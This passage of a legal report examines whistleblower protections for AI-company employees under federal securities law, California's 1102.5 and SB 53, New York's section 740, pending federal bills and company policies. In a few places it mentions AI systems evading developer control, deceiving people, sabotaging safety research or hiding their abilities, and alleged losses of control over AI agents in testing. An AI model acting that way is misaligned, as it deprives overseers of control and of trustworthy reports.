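Her position is strongest if she files the Form TCR before speaking to her manager in October. She could then bring claims under both Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank, though a court would be unlikely to pay her twice for the same lost wages. She could choose between a jury trial under Sarbanes-Oxley and a longer deadline and double back pay under Dodd-Frank. If she also sent the SEC and her manager the same account, the company could not argue that the two reports concerned different subjects.

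### Delay, lost shares and innocent explanations

These cases can take many years. UBS fired Murray in early 2012, and he still had no lasting judgment when the Supreme Court declined to hear his case in November 2025. By then, eight years had passed since the first trial, his lawyer said in Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award* (2025). The Second Circuit's ruling meant UBS did not have to pay the $903,300 verdict or another $1.77 million for his legal bills, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Murray had a strong review, a quick dismissal and a jury verdict in his favor, so an engineer with weaker evidence would probably not win easily.

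Double back pay may also be worth less than it sounds. AI engineers are in demand, and one who earned $300,000 a year and found a similar job after two months would have lost $50,000 in wages, so she would receive $100,000. The law firm Orrick's *Why Securities Lawyers Are the New Employment Lawyers* (2018) warns employers that state-law claims can add punitive damages, which neither federal statute lists as a remedy.

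Whistleblowers who lose their jobs often lose more in equity than in salary. Suppose an engineer would have received $2 million in shares over the next two years if she had stayed. Neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor Dodd-Frank mentions shares. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, she could argue that she needs their value to be made "whole", the statute's word. Dodd-Frank has no such general provision, so she would have to argue that the shares were part of her back pay. If she succeeded, the court might double their value, which gives the company a strong reason to contest the claim. The shares would also be hard to value if the company was still private.

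A judge could order an AI company to reinstate a fired whistleblower, but by then her team might be working on another model and her colleagues might no longer trust her.

Few employers admit they fired someone for reporting fraud. They are more likely to cite poor performance, a reorganization or a breach of security rules, and the explanation may be true. The Supreme Court said in *Murray* that the question is whether the employer would have done the same to an otherwise identical employee who had not reported. If an AI company fired a whistleblower for discussing a test result with an outside researcher, it would help her to show that three colleagues had done the same and kept their jobs, or that she had received a good review the month before her report. If the company had already planned to close her whole team before she reported anything, she would probably lose.

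Reporting in secret can also make a retaliation claim harder to prove. If the company guesses who sent the SEC a tip and fires her, its executives can say they didn't know she had gone to the SEC, and the timing may be her only evidence that they did.

The jurors in Murray's trial asked the judge whether "UBS" meant the person who made the final decision or everyone who had influenced it. The judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew about his complaints had affected the decision because of them. An engineer who emailed her concerns to her manager can at least prove that the manager knew about them. If she reported only to the SEC and did so anonymously, she may have to find a message in which someone at the company named her as the likely source.

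## Protection for safety concerns that involve no securities violation

If an AI company tells its investors the truth about a dangerous model, the SEC has nothing to enforce. An engineer who reports the danger will usually have no protection under Dodd-Frank or Sarbanes-Oxley either, and must rely on state law or her company's own policy. California and New York both protect some warnings about dangers that break no law, but on very different terms. The table compares these protections with a bill that was still before Congress in November 2026.

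| | Who can use it? | What can they report? | To whom? | What can they get? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | A violation of a law or regulation | Any government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | Job, benefits, up to $10,000 per violation, legal fees |
| California SB 53 | Some safety staff at frontier AI companies | A catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate | Court order against retaliation, legal fees, remedies under other laws |
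| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to the public | A supervisor, then any public body | Job, lost pay, up to $10,000, possible punitive damages |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees, former employees and contractors who work on AI | A violation of federal law or a poorly handled danger | Federal authorities, Congress, or someone at the company who can act | Job, double back pay, other losses |
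| OpenAI's own policy | Anyone who works for OpenAI | Misconduct or any AI safety concern | Managers, compliance staff or an anonymous line | A review, and discipline for anyone who retaliates |

### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5, as published on FindLaw, protects an employee only if she has reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of a law or regulation. She can qualify even if reporting problems is part of her job, so the law can protect a safety evaluator who describes a violation to her manager in a routine test report.

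The section also protects some people who have not reported anything. A company may not punish an employee because it thinks she may go to the authorities, or because a family member did. She can also refuse to take part in something illegal.

A company that retaliates can owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, plus her legal fees. It may also have to restore her job and benefits, according to a notice for staff at CSUSB, a California State University campus. The penalty is trivial for a large AI company, so the other remedies matter more.

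The section does not stop a company from acting against employees who violate the confidentiality of its trade secrets. An AI company could therefore claim that it fired an engineer for sending out a secret test report, not for reporting a violation. The federal immunity for whistleblowers who disclose trade secrets could protect her from a lawsuit over the report, but it does not stop the company from firing her.

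The larger problem is that an employee needs a violation to report. Devin Kim's allegations in his lawsuit against xAI and SpaceX, if true, describe a company that was likely to break the law. But Section 1102.5 refers to information that "discloses a violation", so an employee who warns that a careless company will eventually break some law has a weaker claim to protection than one who reports that it has broken a particular law.

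### What SB 53 requires of AI companies

SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, adds to the violations that AI employees can report. It applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties.

AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, has the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone,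 within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers that break these rules can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalties.

A large developer that skips a biological-weapons test promised in its framework violates SB 53 even if it tells its investors that it skipped the test, and an engineer could report the violation.

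The company could avoid this by first removing the promised test from its framework. SB 53 allows changes if the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. After that change, skipping the test would probably be legal.

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The statement does not have to be connected to a sale of securities, so SB 53 can cover a blog post that no investor read. The ban does not apply if the company made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

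These duties help all of a developer's employees in California, not only its safety staff. If a recruiter learned that her company had lied about following its framework, section 1102.5 would protect her from retaliation for reporting the lie as a violation of state law. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for people its own whistleblower rules do not cover.

### Whom SB 53 protects and when

SB 53's whistleblower rules apply to employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator who tests whether a model can help make a virus would almost certainly qualify, but an engineer who works on making models faster might not, even if she came across the same danger. The rules mention only employees, so they probably don't protect a tester at an outside firm from the developer.

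A covered employee can report a lawful danger if she has reasonable cause to believe that it is specific, substantial and the result of a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
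- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count toward the $1 billion threshold. An engineer worried only that a safety failure would ruin shareholders would have to rely on securities law for protection.

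A whistleblower doesn't have to prove that 51 people would die, only that she had good reason to think the risk was real. But the definition leaves out some serious dangers. LawAI gives the example of a model that provides excellent instructions for building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. LawAI was discussing an earlier draft with a threshold of 100 people, but the final list doesn't include conventional explosives either. The definition also wouldn't cover a model that was likely to kill 40 people.

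A covered employee's protection can depend on where she sends a report. SB 53 protects reports to federal authorities and to the attorney general, who runs a whistleblower hotline. The Office of Emergency Services also accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but SB 53's whistleblower rules do not list it. Section 1102.5 protects reports of legal violations to any government agency, including that office, but an employee who reported a lawful danger there might have no protection.

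A frontier developer may not use a contract to prevent a covered employee from making these reports. Employees can sue under this ban, which they cannot do under SEC Rule 21F-17. The ban also covers reports that have nothing to do with investors.

If a whistleblower sues over retaliation, the burden of proof works much as it does under Sarbanes-Oxley. She can also ask for a temporary order against the retaliation while the case continues, which could matter a great deal if she would otherwise wait years for a verdict. The judge must consider whether the company's actions would frighten her colleagues into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal.

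Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. They must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with any officer or director accused in them.

SB 53 does not provide awards for whistleblowers. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of covered employees' reports, which should give outsiders a better idea of how many people use the law.

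### The Midas Project's allegation

About a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating it. The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, according to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). Sam Altman said the model was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

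The framework requires extra safeguards to keep such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from its tests and its experts' assessments that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with the model.

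Nolan reports two objections to this defense. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests.

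OpenAI may be right about what its framework meant, but it chose a bad time to explain it, because a company that interprets its own rule on the day it releases a model has an obvious interest in concluding that it complied. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

The Midas Project had to work from public documents. An OpenAI employee who had seen the autonomy tests could have told the attorney general much more. She would not have needed to be right about the framework, because the law requires only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation. OpenAI's concession that the wording was ambiguous would have helped her show reasonable cause.

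Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can write whatever safety plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. This also limits what the law can do for whistleblowers, since a vague plan is harder to violate.

### Deceiving the public instead of investors

California can use laws other than SB 53 against a company it considers dangerous. In its November 2026 lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of violating California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

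According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation and court orders to stop the alleged practices. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

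The nuisance claim could help whistleblowers. If a court decides that poorly controlled testing is a public nuisance under California's statutes, an employee who reports it could argue that she is reporting a violation of law. Section 1102.5 might then protect her even if the danger fell short of SB 53's threshold. By Hugging Face's account, the attack reached five customer datasets, which is far less harm than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

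Whistleblowers can also report deception to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which sent demands to Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026. The FTC can act on a false safety claim that a company made to its customers, even if no investor relied on or cared about the claim. For example, it could pursue a company that falsely told schools that outside experts had approved its chatbot for children. A Californian who reported this to the FTC could rely on section 1102.5, because deceiving consumers violates a federal statute. But the FTC would have no deception case against a company that described its dangerous model accurately to everyone.

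### New York and other states

New York law comes closer to protecting anyone who warns about a dangerous model. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, the official text of Labor Law section 740, covers an activity that an employee reasonably believes "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The section sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't list specific weapons. An engineer who warned about LawAI's explosives model would have a good claim in New York but might have none in California.

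Section 740 covers current and former employees of any company, and individuals who work as independent contractors. It protects reports to a supervisor or a public body, such as Congress, a state legislature, a court or a government agency, but not reports to journalists or safety groups.

Before going to a public body, an employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that the company would destroy evidence or that her supervisor already knows and will do nothing.

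The order of reporting therefore matters for someone who has both a safety concern and a securities concern. Dodd-Frank protects her only if she writes to the SEC before the retaliation, but section 740 usually requires her to tell a supervisor before she tells any public body, including the SEC. She could file the securities tip with the SEC first and rely on Dodd-Frank to protect her for that report. She could then tell her supervisor about the danger, and go to another agency only if the company failed to act.

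An employee who suffers retaliation has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. She can win back her job and lost pay, plus punitive damages if the company acted willfully or maliciously. But a judge can make her pay the company's legal fees if her lawsuit had no basis in law or fact, so she should get advice before suing over a speculative danger.

New York also has a frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts protected whistleblowers but the final version does not. Davis Polk lists this omission among the main differences from SB 53.

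Section 740 partly makes up for the omission. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, the RAISE Act requires safety frameworks and transparency reports much like California's, and gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Once these duties take effect, section 740 will protect employees who report breaches of them, because it already covers reports of legal violations. But New York employees will not get SB 53's guarantee of an anonymous reporting channel inside the company.

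Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception to states' practice of protecting only reports of legal violations, but Illinois is also an exception. A 2026 Utah bill on frontier AI would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

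### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, and a companion bill is before the House. The Act would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

A security vulnerability is a weakness that could let someone, such as a foreign government, steal AI technology. An AI violation is either an AI-related breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The second kind would cover many dangers that involve no breach of law.

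Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) describe the bill's terms in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), an advocacy group. An employee could report a problem to the attorney general, a regulator, law enforcement, Congress, or someone at the company with authority to deal with it. If she faced retaliation, she could win back her job and receive double back pay with interest and compensation for other losses. As under Sarbanes-Oxley, she would have to show only that her report contributed to the retaliation. No contract could waive her rights or force her into arbitration. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the bill contains no awards for whistleblowers.

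Gitau and colleagues want Congress to pass the bill, but they think several parts of it are weak. They object most strongly to the wording about a company's failure to respond appropriately, which would require an employee to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so if a company held two meetings about a dangerous model and then released it, its lawyers could argue that the meetings qualified. The law that protects federal employees uses almost the same standard for danger without this extra condition.

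The bill covers violations of federal law but not of state law. Most of the specific legal duties on frontier AI companies currently come from the states, so the bill would not protect an engineer who reported a breach of California's SB 53 unless she could also point to a danger or a federal violation.

There is also a gap in protection for outside evaluators. A researcher at a testing organization may see that a developer has published only its favorable results, but she doesn't work for the developer. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover anyone with access to an unreleased AI system under a written agreement.

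Their other proposals deal with the pressures on AI employees in particular. They want the remedies to include equity, and the ban on retaliation to cover threats to an employee's visa. They would also forbid companies to discourage reports, on the model of Rule 21F-17, and fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $200 million per act, more than ten times the SEC's largest penalty for silencing whistleblowers.

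The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws that contain whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. LawAI supports new legislation but takes this worry seriously. If a law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could get a rival's model weights by hiring one of the rival's engineers. Publishing the details of a model's dangerous ability could also help criminals or foreign governments copy it.

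This is a good argument against protecting people who post secrets online, but a weaker one against Grassley's bill, which protects reports made to the government or within the company. It is stronger against one of the changes Gitau and colleagues suggest, which would protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley also tried to pass the act by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that a single senator can block. The act was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500.

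The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, has its own whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues call it a step forward only "to an extent". Obernolte and Trahan have since split the draft into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

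One of these, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the protection that AI employees already have. As introduced in July, it would stop states from regulating developers' risk transparency, audits and incident reports. If Congress overrode those parts of SB 53, an employee who reported that her company had ignored its own framework might no longer be reporting a violation of state law. In November, Trahan described a revised version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast.

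### What the companies promise

AI companies also have their own policies on raising concerns. In a late-2025 survey, OpenAI pointed to a public policy, while xAI and Anthropic reported having private policies, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Anthropic has since published a policy that covers breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

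AIWI explains that Anthropic's policy is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because separate company rules cover other misconduct and violations of law. People can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside service, and the reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework. The channel seems open to research partners and outside evaluators, whom SB 53 does not cover.

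OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is broader and covers any good-faith concern that the company's AI could harm customers, third parties or society. An employee could report a model that gives bad medical advice as well as one that could start an epidemic. She can use an anonymous "Integrity Line" that the compliance team manages, and the company says it cannot trace her through the line's metadata. She can also report to outside authorities, including the SEC and California's attorney general, without telling OpenAI first. This is a large change from the agreements that led to the 2024 complaint.

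Under its policy, OpenAI handles allegations of misconduct differently from safety concerns. If an allegation is credible, investigators gather documents, interview people and decide whether anyone broke a law or company policy. For a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team may send the concern to senior leaders or to the board's safety committee, but the policy expressly does not treat this process as a formal investigation.

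An employee's wording could therefore affect what happens to her report. The policy lists failure to follow the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern. But since January 2026, such a failure can also violate SB 53, and the policy treats violations of AI safety law as misconduct. An employee who discovers such a failure should say that she thinks the company has broken the law, and ask for an investigation.

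The policy also provides for less feedback on safety concerns than SB 53 does. Compliance staff will tell an employee when they have finished their review, but SB 53 entitles covered employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to monthly updates.

OpenAI forbids retaliation and may fire a manager who retaliates. But the company decides whether retaliation occurred, and its definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which is often how an employer explains a dismissal. As AIWI points out, internal policies generally do not create rights that a court will enforce, and American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss employees at will. A fired engineer whose only protection is the policy may have to ask the company to reconsider, whereas one with a claim under SB 53 or section 740 can take it to a judge.

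AIWI also cites research by Kohn and others which found that more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. This is a good reason to check which laws apply before using a company's hotline. It does not prove that internal reporting is more dangerous, because most whistleblowers report internally first.

OpenAI does not protect leaks. In its announcement of the policy, OpenAI (2026) said that its confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. The policy recognizes that the law in the European Union may, in limited circumstances, protect an employee who goes to the press, such as when the authorities have not acted in time. It mentions no similar right for employees in the United States.

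These disputes can be hard to judge from outside. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said that the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee. She denies this.

Even if her account is correct, it is unclear which law would protect her. Harm to children from a chatbot would rarely meet SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 would apply only if she had reasonable cause to believe she was reporting a violation of law. In New York, she could have argued that the product posed a substantial and specific danger to public health. OpenAI's policy plainly covers concerns like hers, but the company would decide whether its own explanation for firing her was true.
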